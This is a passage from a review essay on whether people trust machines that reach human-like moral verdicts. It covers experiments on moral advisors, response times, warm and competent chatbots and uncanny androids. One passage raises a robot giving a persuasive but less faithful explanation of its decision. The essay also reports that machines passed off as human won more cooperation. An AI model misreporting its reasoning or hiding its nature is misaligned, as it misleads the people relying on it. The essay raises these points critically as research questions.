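A robot on the combined model would use both processes and either switch between them or weigh one against the other. Under Greene's original theory, the robot would first react against deceiving the resident, then might override that reaction after considering her health. In Bago and De Neys's version, concern for her health could be as immediate as the aversion to deceiving her, and the stronger would prevail. A robot with Cushman's two systems would compare a stored value for deceiving patients with the predicted results of a missed dose. Its designer would have to decide how to weight them, and in a close case that decision would determine whether the robot puts the pills in the jam.

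## Do people trust machines more when they reach the moral verdicts a human would?

A resident whose care robot refuses to hide pills in her jam cannot tell from the refusal whether the robot applied a principle, reacted out of something like habit or compared two stored values. If human-like verdicts are enough to win her trust, designers could copy the verdicts without knowing how humans reach them. To test this, researchers have to find out how much less people trust a machine simply because it is a machine, and how much its particular decision affects their trust.

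### Reluctance to let machines decide

Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) reported nine studies of whether people want machines to make moral decisions at all. Each of the first four had about 240 participants from the United States and Canada. Half read about a human who had to make a decision and half about a machine, and they rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that agent to decide. For life-and-death decisions on the road, the average rating was 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program. For parole decisions, it was 3.42 for a committee and 1.80 for a supercomputer.

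People might object to machines only because they expect them to decide badly, so in other studies Bigman and Gray gave the human and the machine the same decision and the same result. In one story, a doctor or a computer chose risky spinal surgery for an injured child, who died. In another, an officer or a computer fired a missile that missed a terrorist and killed four children. The computer still scored lower than the human, with 1.91 against 2.81 for the surgery and 1.69 against 2.97 for the missile. The aversion persisted even in stories that ended well.

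Bigman and Gray's explanation was that people think moral decisions require a complete mind, and that machines lack one. In the parole study, participants gave the supercomputer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, or feeling. The committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. Both differences statistically accounted for part of the machine's lower acceptability. Agency accounted for about half of the gap in the parole study and experience for about a tenth, while in the missile study experience accounted for two-thirds. The wording may partly explain this difference between the studies, because the missile story described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the parole story did not.

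These analyses are correlational, and an experiment gave less support to the emotional half of the explanation. When Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of experience, people were no more willing to let it decide. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the aversion. Describing it as more expert than a human also helped, but only when the description made its greater expertise very obvious.

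The ratings measure whether people would permit a machine to decide, which is not quite the same as trust. A resident might think a robot should never decide about her medicine, yet trust it more after seeing it decide well. The studies also compared humans with machines that did the same thing, so they cannot show whether a different verdict would have raised the machine's ratings.

### What a verdict reveals about a person

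People's moral verdicts affect how much others trust them. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, showed 195 Americans how two other people had supposedly answered the footbridge dilemma. One would push the man because saving five lives is better than saving one, while the other would not because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". Participants rated the second person as considerably more moral and more trustworthy.

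The researchers then used a trust game, in which an investor decides how much of a sum of money to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. When the money was hypothetical, 219 participants sent 63% of it to a partner who had given the deontological answer and 40% to one who had given the utilitarian answer. In a version with real money, 144 participants each dealt with only one partner, and the figures were 59% and 40%.

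Agreement with the partner's verdict does not fully explain the greater trust in the deontological partner. Over 70% of participants also refused to push the man, but the minority who would push him generally showed no preference between the partners, and in the hypothetical game they even expected the deontological one to return more. A dislike of physical violence does not fully explain it either. When the dilemma used a switch that opened a trapdoor under the man instead of a push, 101 participants still sent more to the deontological partner, though the gap shrank to 67% against 56%.

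Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets successfully replicated the main result in 2017, according to *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. But the preference for the deontological answer is strongest when the plan uses the victim as a means, as in the footbridge case, and it weakens or disappears in the switch case, where the death is a side effect. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) have since questioned how general the pattern is in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*.

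Everett and colleagues explained the preference by partner choice. People benefit from cooperating with reliable partners, so they look for signs of reliability, and others gain by showing them. Someone who thinks stealing is always wrong seems less likely to steal from a friend than someone who thinks it depends on the consequences. Refusing to push the man may also be a sign of emotions that people value in a partner, such as empathy and a horror of hurting others.

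If the emotions matter, a utilitarian who finds the choice painful should lose less trust. In a further experiment with 292 participants, the partner added that the decision had been either very easy or very difficult. Participants judged utilitarians who had found it difficult to be more moral than those who had found it easy, and ranked them higher as potential partners. They also rated these conflicted utilitarians as more trustworthy, but that difference was not statistically reliable, and the difficulty of the choice made no reliable difference to how much money participants sent. The researchers overstated the result in a popular article on the Oxford Martin School's website, which said that people trusted conflicted utilitarians "just as much" as those who refused.

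A related explanation is that consequentialists are harder to predict. In a conversation with Crockett in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people cannot fully trust a consequentialist, who might decide to break a rule in dealing with them. Similarly, a resident cannot fully trust a robot that would deceive her whenever the benefits were large enough, because she cannot know when it would do so.

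The evidence for this explanation is mixed, according to the research review in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025). Turpin and colleagues found in 2021 that people saw utilitarians as less predictable and less moral, and that the difference disappeared when the utilitarians seemed more predictable. In the same year, Walker and colleagues found that people preferred predictable wrongdoers to unpredictable ones. But one of the 2016 experiments compared a person who always followed rules, even when this did harm, with one who would break a rule out of respect for what the people affected wanted. Participants trusted the second person more, although the first was easier to predict.

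These findings do not show that people would trust a machine as much as a person for reaching the same verdict. Refusing to push the man suggests that a person has empathy or a commitment to others, and observers may doubt that a machine has either. In their popular article, the 2016 researchers predicted that people would remain suspicious of a machine that perfectly mimicked human judgements, because they would know it had reached them by calculation.

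### Artificial moral advisors

Myers and Everett tested whether people's distrust of utilitarians extends to artificial moral advisors. They ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom.

In the first study, 1,008 participants each read two dilemmas, with advice from either two human experts or two artificial advisors. In one dilemma, the harm was a means to saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding in a cellar, or crashing into a motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up. In the other, the harm was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients to a room with one. One advisor recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and the other rejected it because killing is wrong. Human and artificial advisors gave their reasons in the same words.

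Participants trusted artificial advisors less than human ones. They were also less willing to rely on them for other issues, and more inclined to blame someone who followed their advice. Still, the artificial advisors tended to score above the midpoint of the trust scale, so participants did not reject them outright.

Trust also depended on the advice. Participants trusted utilitarian advisors less than deontological ones when the harm was a means to an end, but more when it was a side effect. The pattern was much the same for human and machine advisors, so a machine could gain some trust by giving the advice that people preferred, but it started from a lower level of trust than a human did.

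These preferences partly reflected participants' agreement with the advice. About 70% favoured the sacrifice when the harm was a side effect, but only 42% did when it was a means. Myers and Everett therefore adjusted the results for how far each participant agreed. Agreement strongly predicted trust, but after the adjustment participants trusted deontological advisors more in both types of dilemma, even though most people favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect type.

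The second study, with 1,030 participants, compared two demands of utilitarianism. One is instrumental harm, the willingness to injure someone for a greater benefit, which the researchers again tested with the cases of the baby and the motorcyclist. The other is impartial beneficence, giving strangers' interests the same weight as those of people close to us. In one impartial beneficence case, a woman could spend a week building houses for a charity or stay with her lonely mother, who was recovering from an operation. In the other, a man could give his savings to an anti-malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

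Participants trusted utilitarian advisors less in cases of both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. For impartial beneficence, the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice. People had distrusted the advisor who favoured the charities mainly because they disagreed with the advice. For instrumental harm, the distrust remained and was stronger towards human advisors than artificial ones, so an artificial advisor gained less trust than a human did by refusing to endorse the harm.

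Expectations may help explain why. Participants found deontological advice more surprising from an artificial advisor and utilitarian advice more surprising from a human. They generally trusted advisors less when the advice surprised them. A machine that unexpectedly refuses to sacrifice the baby may therefore lose a little of the trust it gains by refusing. This is only a partial explanation, because surprise reduced trust in utilitarian advisors more than in deontological ones.

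In both studies, participants who agreed with an artificial advisor were less confident that they would agree with its future advice than participants who agreed with a human advisor. They seemed to think a machine's good advice was partly luck. Participants who expected to keep agreeing with an advisor trusted it more, so these doubts could reduce trust even in a machine that had given advice they agreed with. For example, a family might approve of the robot's refusal to hide the pills but be unsure whether they would agree with its decision about a locked door.

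Myers and Everett then examined whether people distrust machines because they expect them to be erratic. In a study with 189 participants, three unidentified advisors each judged three versions of the crying baby dilemma. All of them rejected the sacrifice in the first version. In another, the father would use a pillow instead of his hand, which should make no moral difference. In the other, the baby's death would save a hundred people instead of five, which arguably should. One advisor rejected the sacrifice every time, one changed its answer only for the hundred people, and one changed it only for the pillow. Participants rated their trust in the advisors before learning that at least one was artificial.

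Participants most trusted the advisor that always refused, and also thought it the most likely to be human. They least trusted the one whose answer depended on the pillow, and thought it the most likely to be a machine. The researchers had predicted that people would most trust the one whose answer depended on the number of lives.

But most participants had thought the sacrifice wrong even to save a hundred people, and no advisor had consistently favoured it. The final study, with 377 participants, therefore used a more evenly balanced dilemma and added an advisor who always gave the utilitarian answer. In it, an armed man tells an employee called James to kill a random colleague, or a bomb will kill the others. The irrelevant change replaced James with Julie, and the relevant one raised the number of people at risk from five to about a thousand. Participants again most trusted the advisor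 who always rejected the sacrifice, and 38% picked it as the most likely human. The consistent utilitarian was picked as the most likely machine by 48.5%.

People therefore seem to expect machines to be utilitarian more than they expect them to be erratic. Myers and Everett also concluded that people value consistency, but the evidence for this is less clear. People trusted the consistent utilitarian more than the advisor that changed its answer for Julie, but in the direct comparison it did not score reliably higher than the one that changed its answer when a thousand lives were at stake.

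These results partly support the hypothesis that people trust machines more when they behave like humans. People trusted the advisor whose answers seemed most human more than the others, but they trusted a machine less than a human who gave the same answers. The four studies measured trust with a single question about trustworthiness, which does not separate capacity trust from moral trust.

### Different standards for machines

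Other experiments suggest that people want machines to be more utilitarian than humans. In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues reported that people blamed a human more for sacrificing one person to save four, but blamed a robot more for failing to do so. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), by Malle, Scheutz and two other researchers, examines whether the robot's appearance affected this difference.

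Participants read about a repairman, a robot or an artificial intelligence checking the railway in a coal mine. Four miners are in a train that has no brakes and is heading for a wall. The agent can divert the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner. The story came with drawings, which showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid, but the text was the same for both robots.

In the first experiment, with 633 participants, the repairman received an average of 47.9 points of blame for diverting the train and 27.8 for leaving it alone. The mechanical robot received 24.0 for diverting it and 31.4 for leaving it alone. The humanoid robot and the artificial intelligence followed the same pattern as the repairman. These results come from the neutrally worded version. When the text emphasised the single miner who would die, the difference between the repairman and the mechanical robot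 disappeared.

A second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the difference. People blamed every agent, including the mechanical robot, more for diverting the train. In a third experiment, with 423 participants, the agent had to drop a heavy cart onto the track to slow the train. When participants saw pictures, the human received 49.9 points of blame for acting and 32.2 for not acting, while the mechanical robot received 33.6 and 38.7. The difference between these patterns fell just short of statistical significance, and the humanoid robot again resembled the human.

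Malle and Scheutz suggested that a mechanical appearance makes people think of a rational agent that feels little guilt, so they find the sacrifice more acceptable. The evidence is tentative. In the first experiment, judgments of the mechanical robot differed reliably from judgments of the human, but the difference between the two robots was not statistically reliable. People also seem mainly to have excused the mechanical robot for acting. When it did nothing, they blamed it only slightly more than they blamed the human for doing nothing.

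Blame also did not reliably predict trust. In the first experiment, participants rated how far they would trust and rely on the agent, how intelligent it was and how well its co-workers liked it. Agents that diverted the train scored higher on these questions combined, including the human, whom participants blamed more for diverting it. The human also scored higher than the machines for either choice.

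Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) used the mine story again in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, but this time a human or robot assistant advised the repairman whether to divert the train. They examined trust more closely by using Ullman and Malle's questionnaire to score capacity trust and moral trust separately. Of the 555 people they recruited, between 71 and 77 remained in each of the four groups after exclusions.

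Advice to divert the train increased both kinds of trust, whether it came from the human or the robot. On a scale from 0 to 7, average moral trust was 4.41 for advisors who recommended the sacrifice and 3.80 for those who opposed it. But robots were still trusted less than humans. Their moral trust averaged 3.66, compared with 4.55 for humans, and the analysis favoured a gap of the same size for both kinds of advice.

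Capacity trust followed a different pattern. When the robot and the human both recommended the sacrifice, the robot scored 5.15 and the human 4.66. When both opposed it, the robot scored 3.86 and the human 4.19, a difference too small to be conclusive. A robot could therefore seem more capable than a human who gave the same advice, but less sincere and ethical. Researchers would miss this if they asked only a single question about trust.

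The robot also received more blame than the human, especially when it advised against the sacrifice (5.26 versus 3.39 on a scale from 0 to 10). Starr and colleagues had expected people to prefer human advisors who opposed the sacrifice, since people often blame humans less for not acting, but the results contradicted this. They proposed that people think both humans and robots ought to save the larger number, but sympathise with a human who cannot bring himself to kill. Advisors get less of this sympathy because they do not have to do the killing.

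A much broader project, *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021), also found that people judge humans and machines by different standards. In it, 5,904 people in the United States read about accidents, unfair hiring, surveillance and many other situations in which either a human or a machine was responsible. The researchers concluded that people judge humans largely by their intentions and machines largely by the outcome. More precisely, judgments of machines depended mainly on the perceived harm, while judgments of humans depended on the combination of harm and intention.

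People also tended to see either a lot of intention or very little in a human's action, but saw a narrower range of intention in a machine's. As a result, they forgave humans more readily than machines for accidents, and judged humans more harshly for some actions that looked deliberate, such as unfair treatment. If a nurse and a robot each gave a resident a double dose by mistake, people would probably excuse the nurse more easily, because she plainly meant no harm.

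Hidalgo and colleagues think this principle can explain why people prefer utilitarian decisions from machines. People judge a machine only by the outcome, and one death is better than four. They also judge a human who causes that one death for intending it. This fits Malle's results. However, Bigman and Gray found that people still objected to machines making the decision when it turned out well.

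People may also judge robots and humans by different standards in care. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, work by the psychologist Michael Laakasuo suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey out of respect for a patient's autonomy. If that result is reliable, people would more readily accept a care robot refusing the doctor's order about the jam than a nurse doing so.

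### Why the results conflict

Some studies have found no special standard for machines. Myers and Everett describe a 2019 experiment by Young and Monroe on a self-driving car in a dilemma like the switch case. People trusted agents that made the utilitarian choice more than those that did not, and trusted humans more than machines, but the choice affected trust in both equally. Hidalgo and colleagues also used 200 participants to repeat the original comparison of a human and a robot in the mine dilemma. The difference was in the same direction as Malle's, but small and not statistically significant.

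*New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) reports three experiments by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues with Chinese students. In the first, 195 students judged a human or an artificial agent in the switch case. They rated the human's decision as more moral and blamed the machine more, whichever choice it made. In the second, 194 students judged the footbridge case and condemned pushing the man equally in humans and machines. In the third, 236 students judged both dilemmas, and their ratings of morality and wrongness did not depend on the agent. However, they considered action in the switch case less permissible for a machine and blamed the machine more. This is the opposite of what Malle's first experiment would suggest.

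Much of the apparent conflict between the findings arises because the studies used different dilemmas. Malle, Starr and Young all used cases in which the death is a side effect of saving others, and most people favour the sacrifice. Myers and Everett also found that people trusted utilitarian advisors more in these cases, before adjusting for agreement. Their evidence against utilitarian machines comes mainly from cases in which someone has to smother a baby or kill a colleague. A designer therefore cannot infer from either kind of dilemma alone whether people want utilitarian machines in general.

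The agent's role matters too. Malle's robot decided and acted, while the machines in the studies by Starr and by Myers and Everett only gave advice. Bigman and Gray found that people object less to a machine advising than to it deciding. A human still makes the final decision when a machine advises, so people may also care less about whether the machine feels how serious the choice is.

The researchers also asked different questions. Permissibility concerns who should decide, blame concerns what an agent has done, and trust concerns what it will do next. Even within one experiment, Malle's participants blamed the repairman more for one action but had a better overall opinion of him when he took it. Results about blame alone therefore cannot show whether a verdict will make people trust a machine more or less.

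Excluding participants may also have affected the results. Starr and colleagues excluded 38.9% of the people who read about the robot because they rejected it as a target of blame. This made sense for comparing blame, since many such people give a robot a score of zero for reasons unrelated to its decision. But the trust scores also omit these people, some of whom may have been the least willing to see a robot as a moral agent. In Malle's first experiment, by contrast, excluding such people did not change the main difference in blame.

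Most of these studies (those by Everett, Malle, Bigman, Young, Hidalgo and Starr) appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their participants had to imagine a machine that discussed moral problems. Myers and Everett published their four studies later, but avoided the look of existing chatbots because they did not want participants to think about tools not designed to give moral advice. People who now consult a chatbot every day may have different expectations.

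More recent work suggests that moral impressions matter for trust in systems people know. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite a study by Claessens and Everett of trust in AI generally and in twenty specific systems. People's overall trust depended both on how capable and reliable they thought a system was and on how ethical and sincere it seemed. The study dealt with general impressions, so it does not show how much a system's verdicts contribute to them.

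## Does it help if a machine seems to deliberate, to feel or to look human?

A machine can reach the verdict people want and still differ from a human in its decision process, manner and appearance. A resident can see her care robot's face and hear its tone of voice, but she cannot see how it reaches a decision. She has to guess this from signs such as how long the robot takes to answer and whether it gives reasons. If a human-like process wins trust, it can do so only through such signs, which a machine can show without having that process.

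### The folk theory of fast and slow thinking

Most people believe, from experience or from popular books, that others sometimes answer by instinct and sometimes think things through. Bonnefon and Rahwan (2020), in *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow*, call this belief the folk theory of Fast and Slow Thinking, capitalised to distinguish it from psychologists' dual-process theories. People may apply the folk theory to machines even though machines do not think fast or slow in the sense that humans do, and it can affect trust whether or not it is true.

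In the folk theory, Fast Thinking takes in a lot of information with little effort. It relies on rules of thumb that the thinker cannot explain, and it gives too much weight to what is usual or familiar. Slow Thinking handles little information at a time, but it follows explicit rules, provides reasons and corrects the errors of Fast Thinking. Bonnefon and Rahwan inferred this account from experiments on how people respond to signs of intuition or reflection in others. They knew of no systematic study of what the folk theory contains.

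People also think that objective tasks, such as complex numerical problems, call for explicit rules, and that subjective tasks, such as recognising a good joke, call for instinct. They trust machines more with numerical problems than with jokes, hiring or other people's emotions. Bonnefon and Rahwan conclude that people trust machines to Think Slow but not to Think Fast. This may be changing, because Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people who learn that machines can Think Fast start to trust them with subjective tasks too.

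Bonnefon and Rahwan infer that people would be more likely to trust a machine that seemed able to think in both ways, since it could handle both kinds of task. If they are right, designers would have a reason to build on the combined model, or at least to make a machine appear to use it. But this is a conjecture, because their article reviews other researchers' experiments and does not test the idea.

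It is also unclear whether a moral decision counts as an objective or a subjective task. Someone who thinks of morality as a set of rules may see the question of the pills in the jam as objective and be content to leave it to a machine, while someone who thinks morality takes compassion will see it as subjective. A display of careful reasoning could therefore reassure the resident's son but confirm her daughter's suspicion that the robot does not care.

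### How people recognise slow thinking

Time and effort are the main signs that a person is Thinking Slow. People believe that someone who thinks longer is more likely to be right, at least about a difficult question. They also expect bad news when someone thinks before speaking, because bad news takes more care to phrase.

A machine can also seem to deliberate by correcting its own mistakes. Bonnefon and Rahwan imagine a program that advises a judge on parole. After a few months, it reports that it has found a racial bias in its recommendations and will now try to be more lenient to Black defendants. The judge might trust the program more because it found the bias, or less because it had been biased. There is some reason to expect less trust, since people who see a mistake lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human. People are more willing to use an imperfect program if they can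 adjust it themselves, but Bonnefon and Rahwan did not know whether a program's promise to fix itself would have the same effect.

People also associate giving reasons with Slow Thinking, but explanations are an unreliable guide to a machine's process, because a machine that runs on a neural network can seldom explain itself both simply and exactly. Its designers have to balance how faithful an explanation is against how simple and persuasive it is. Suppose a care robot has two possible explanations for calling the nurse, and the slightly less accurate one is much more convincing. If the robot gives that one, it is doing something like post hoc reasoning, and the resident may trust it for reasons that did not produce its decision. Bonnefon and Rahwan suggest that people might tolerate some of this, since humans rationalise too. Even if designers could take advantage of that tolerance, it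 might be unethical to do so.

### Slow answers from people and from machines

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first, 304 people imagined being university admissions officers predicting how well applicants would do. They consulted either a colleague or an algorithm, and read that the prediction had come, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause". Participants thought the colleague's slow predictions were more accurate than the quick ones, but the algorithm's slow predictions were less accurate. A second study, in which 302 people considered sales forecasts, gave the same result.

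The third study, with 486 people, examined why. Among those who read about a human, 81% thought that forecasting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% of those who read about an algorithm thought it was easy for an algorithm. Both groups took slowness as a sign of effort, but effort made the prediction seem better only when it came from a human. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human's perceived accuracy rose from 3.34 for quick predictions to 4.85 for slow ones, while the algorithm's fell from 4.91 to 4.69. Slowness therefore helped the human much more than it harmed the algorithm, and their slow predictions received similar scores.

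If the perceived difficulty of the task explains the difference, people should think better of a slow machine when the task is hard. Efendić and colleagues tested this in two studies of 100 people each by describing some predictions as easy and others as very difficult. Participants rated slow difficult predictions as more accurate than quick difficult ones, whether they came from a human or an algorithm. However, across easy and difficult predictions combined, speed made no reliable difference to ratings of the algorithms.

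Experience seems to make people less patient with slow machines. In a study of football predictions, 236 people saw twelve predictions from an algorithm that was either always quick or always slow. The slow algorithm scored 0.44 points lower than the quick one on the first match and 0.78 points lower on the last. A resident who deals with the same robot every day may therefore mind its pauses more than a visitor does. In another study, 200 people each chose three predictions that would earn them money if correct, and 63.5% of their choices were predictions the algorithm had made quickly.

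Some evidence points the other way. In a supplementary study by Efendić and colleagues, people rated even an algorithm's predictions as more accurate when they were slow, if the algorithm had only average expertise. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. They had in mind algorithms that help people make important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns that people may trust slow AI systems too much if they take a long response time as a sign of quality.

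The difficulty explanation could reconcile these results if people think forecasting sales is easy for a machine but advising on parole is not. It would also suggest that people might trust a machine more if it pauses before a moral decision, since they may regard such decisions as especially hard for it. But Efendić and colleagues asked only about predictions. They noted that moral judgements might work differently and left the question to future research.

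### The preference for deliberation

People respect slow thinking in other people even when it does not produce better answers. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) showed participants short descriptions of people solving complex reasoning problems. Some followed their intuition and spent little time or effort, while others reflected deeply. Each description either gave the person's past accuracy as very high or very low, or did not mention it. Participants typically rated how good the person was at reasoning, how smart they were and how far they would follow the person's advice.

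Participants consistently rated deliberate reasoners above intuitive ones, even when the descriptions gave both an accuracy score of 95%. The gap was widest when participants knew nothing about accuracy, which suggests that they partly used deliberation as a clue to it.

In the preprint *Folk Thinking, Fast and Slow*, De Neys and Raoelison report thirteen studies and find that people prefer deliberative thinkers to intuitive ones. Eleven of the studies had human participants, 3,066 in total according to the preprint. In the other two, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 supplied the ratings, which showed the same preference. In one of the human studies, participants could win a pound by betting on someone who went on to solve a problem; 76.8% bet on the accurate deliberator and 21.6% on the accurate intuitive reasoner. The preference also survived time pressure and a distracting memory task, so it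 seems to be largely intuitive itself. *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2026) found it again in a later study of 241 people.

None of the thirteen studies involved moral decisions, and the reasoners were always people. De Neys and Raoelison suggest that the public may also place more trust in AI systems that visibly deliberate. The response-time experiments are a reason for caution, since they show that the same sign can raise trust in a human and lower it in a machine. Willingness to follow someone's advice on a reasoning problem is also closer to capacity trust than to moral trust.

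Visible deliberation might increase moral trust in a machine indirectly, by making the machine look intelligent. In nine studies with 3,895 people, Myers and Everett found that people expect a more intelligent AI system to be more moral. But the link between deliberation and apparent intelligence comes from research on human reasoners, so this indirect effect needs to be tested with machines.

People do not always want deliberation, even from other people. De Neys and Raoelison expected that someone who asks a partner "Do you love me?" would prefer a quick answer. *Deciding to be authentic* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2022) proposes that people favour intuition for some decisions because they associate it with authenticity. People may want deliberation for some moral decisions and intuition for others. Most people want a judge to think hard about a sentence, but a patient might be hurt to learn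 that a friend had thought hard about whether to visit.

### What a quick decision says about character

In moral matters, people use the speed of a decision to judge the decision-maker's character as well as the decision's accuracy. Efendić and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, in which participants read about two people who each found a wallet full of cash and kept it. Participants judged the one who decided quickly to be more dishonest than the slower one, who had seemed to have doubts.

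Bonnefon and Rahwan write that people generally see a strong link between a Fast Thinker's actions and moral character, but are less sure of that link in a Slow Thinker. This suggests that a quick good deed should earn more credit than a hesitant one. For example, a nurse who refuses at once to hide the pills would seem more honest than one who refuses after thinking it over.

Hesitating over a moral choice can raise or lower trust, depending on the kind of choice. Tetlock and colleagues (2000), as summarised by Efendić and colleagues, distinguished tragic trade-offs from taboo ones. In a tragic trade-off, both options sacrifice something of great moral importance, as when a nurse can reach only one of two residents in time. Taking time over the choice shows that she understands how serious it is, and people trust her more. A taboo trade-off sets something of great moral importance against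 something like money. If a relative offers the nurse a bribe to change a resident's treatment, people trust her less if she even considers it.

These findings concern people, and they depend on what observers think a pause means. A resident who sees a nurse hesitate may infer that she is torn, much as Everett's participants had a higher opinion of utilitarians who had found the choice difficult. The same pause in a robot may suggest to the resident only that its processor is slow. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people might even take a machine's slowness as a sign of a fault in its program. A robot might avoid this by saying why it has paused, but the effect would then depend largely on its manner.

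### Warm and competent chatbots

Kušić and Nurkić argued that people distrust machines because they seem cold, and Malle thought that sympathetic language might earn a robot some trust. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao that comes close to testing these ideas. In the experiment, 447 people in China chatted live with an AI program.

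Each participant first spent about six minutes in a twenty-turn conversation with a chatbot about stress and how to cope with it. Some talked to a warm chatbot that expressed care and used emojis. Others talked to one that was formal, logical and efficient, a style the researchers called competent. Participants then read a moral dilemma in which people faced either non-fatal harm or death. The chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted harm for a better outcome or refused to cause it. Finally, participants rated the chatbot's moral agency, moral emotion and trustworthiness.

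Tone alone had little effect on how much moral agency or emotion people saw in the chatbot. When the stakes were low, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more capable of moral emotion and more trustworthy. In life-or-death dilemmas, they saw more agency and emotion in the competent chatbot, particularly when it recommended accepting harm to save more people. Zhang concluded that trust depends on whether how a chatbot communicates suits the situation.

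Participants also credited the chatbot with slightly more moral emotion when it accepted the sacrifice than when it refused. Everett and colleagues had suggested that people may see a human's refusal to sacrifice someone as a sign of empathy. Zhang's explanation is that participants took the chatbot's answer as a sign of concern for saving as many lives as possible.

The result partly supports Kušić and Nurkić, since warmth helped when little was at stake, but it counts against making a machine as warm as possible in every situation. A gentle, chatty robot may suit a resident who refuses a vitamin tablet, while a resident who refuses a heart drug may want the robot to state plainly the risk and the reasons for calling a nurse.

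In the experiment, the competent chatbot was both less warm and more logical than the warm one, so either difference could explain why people rated it higher in grave dilemmas. Dolan reports these higher ratings for agency and emotion, but does not say that trust rose in the same way. Participants were mostly young, urban and highly educated, and they used the chatbot only once. Zhang thought trust might develop differently over repeated use.

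### Human-like cars and human-like faces

In 2014, Waytz, Heafner and Epley reported that people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, cite this study among several experiments that made machines more human-like. Driving depends largely on ability, so the result mainly concerns capacity trust.

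A human-like appearance can count against a machine that has to make a moral choice. In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) tested whether the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at robots that look almost human, affects what people think of a robot's moral decisions. They used pictures of four agents: a man; Asimo, a Honda robot that plainly looks like a machine; Sonny, an android from the film *I, Robot*; and "iClooney", which the researchers made by merging Sonny's picture with a human face. Earlier tests had shown that people found Sonny somewhat creepy and iClooney very creepy.

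In the first experiment, 150 people at a public library in Finland read three sacrificial dilemmas with one of the pictures beside the text. They learned what the agent had decided and rated the decision from "very immoral" to "very moral". They rated the same decisions as less moral when they came from Sonny or iClooney than when they came from the man or Asimo. The researchers considered about 19 people per group too few, so they repeated the experiment online with 398 people and four dilemmas. They found the same valley, and in this experiment it did not depend on whether the agent had made the utilitarian or the deontological choice.

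A general dislike of robots does not easily explain the lower ratings, since Asimo did not receive them. Differences in perceived agency do not seem to explain them either. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated Asimo's agency at 4.32, Sonny's at 4.61 and iClooney's at 4.33.

Laakasuo and colleagues prefer an explanation based on categories. An android that could be either a person or a machine takes effort to classify, and that effort is unpleasant. People may also judge it by human norms while feeling that it is not really human. It is less clear whether creepiness itself matters, because iClooney was creepier than Sonny but its decisions did not score significantly lower.

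This could explain why human features help a car and harm an android. A car with human features is still obviously a car, so the features may just make it seem more capable. An android's face is human enough that people start to treat it as a person, but not enough to convince them that it is one. Malle and Scheutz's humanoid robot, which people judged much as they judged the human, may have avoided this problem because the drawings did not look eerie. A machine that passes completely for a human might avoid it too. Bonnefon and Rahwan cite an experiment in which people cooperated less with machines that were identified as machines than with machines that behaved identically but were passed off as human.

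The car and android experiments also differ in what they measured. The car experiment measured trust in a machine's driving, while the android experiment measured how moral people thought a choice was. A passenger could trust the car to stay in its lane and still object to how it chose between two pedestrians. To separate the effects of appearance and task, an experiment would need to give plain cars, human-like cars and androids the same moral choice and the same practical task. Laakasuo and colleagues left open whether their effect extends beyond sacrificial dilemmas.

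Berberich and Diepold predicted that machines whose behaviour is almost human would unsettle people. Experiments on the moral uncanny valley provide related evidence, but they tested the effect of faces. They varied the pictures and kept the decisions the same, so they do not show how people would react to a machine whose moral behaviour was nearly but not quite right, whether it was an android or a plain dispenser.

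### Describing a machine as an agent or as able to feel

An android's face may suggest both that it can plan and that it can feel. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues left out pictures and varied a few words of description. In the United Kingdom, 625 participants gave valid answers after reading about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The researchers described each machine as capable of agency, experience, both or neither. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional nine of Alice's actions were, including causing a traffic accident, paying women less and digging through a grave by mistake.

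The researchers then estimated how perceived harm (H) and perceived intention (I), each from 0 to 1, combine to produce perceived wrongness (W):

Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

The HI term makes harm count for more when it seems intentional. The formula for low-agency machines has no HI term, so a given harm adds the same amount to people's condemnation of such a machine whether or not it seems intentional.

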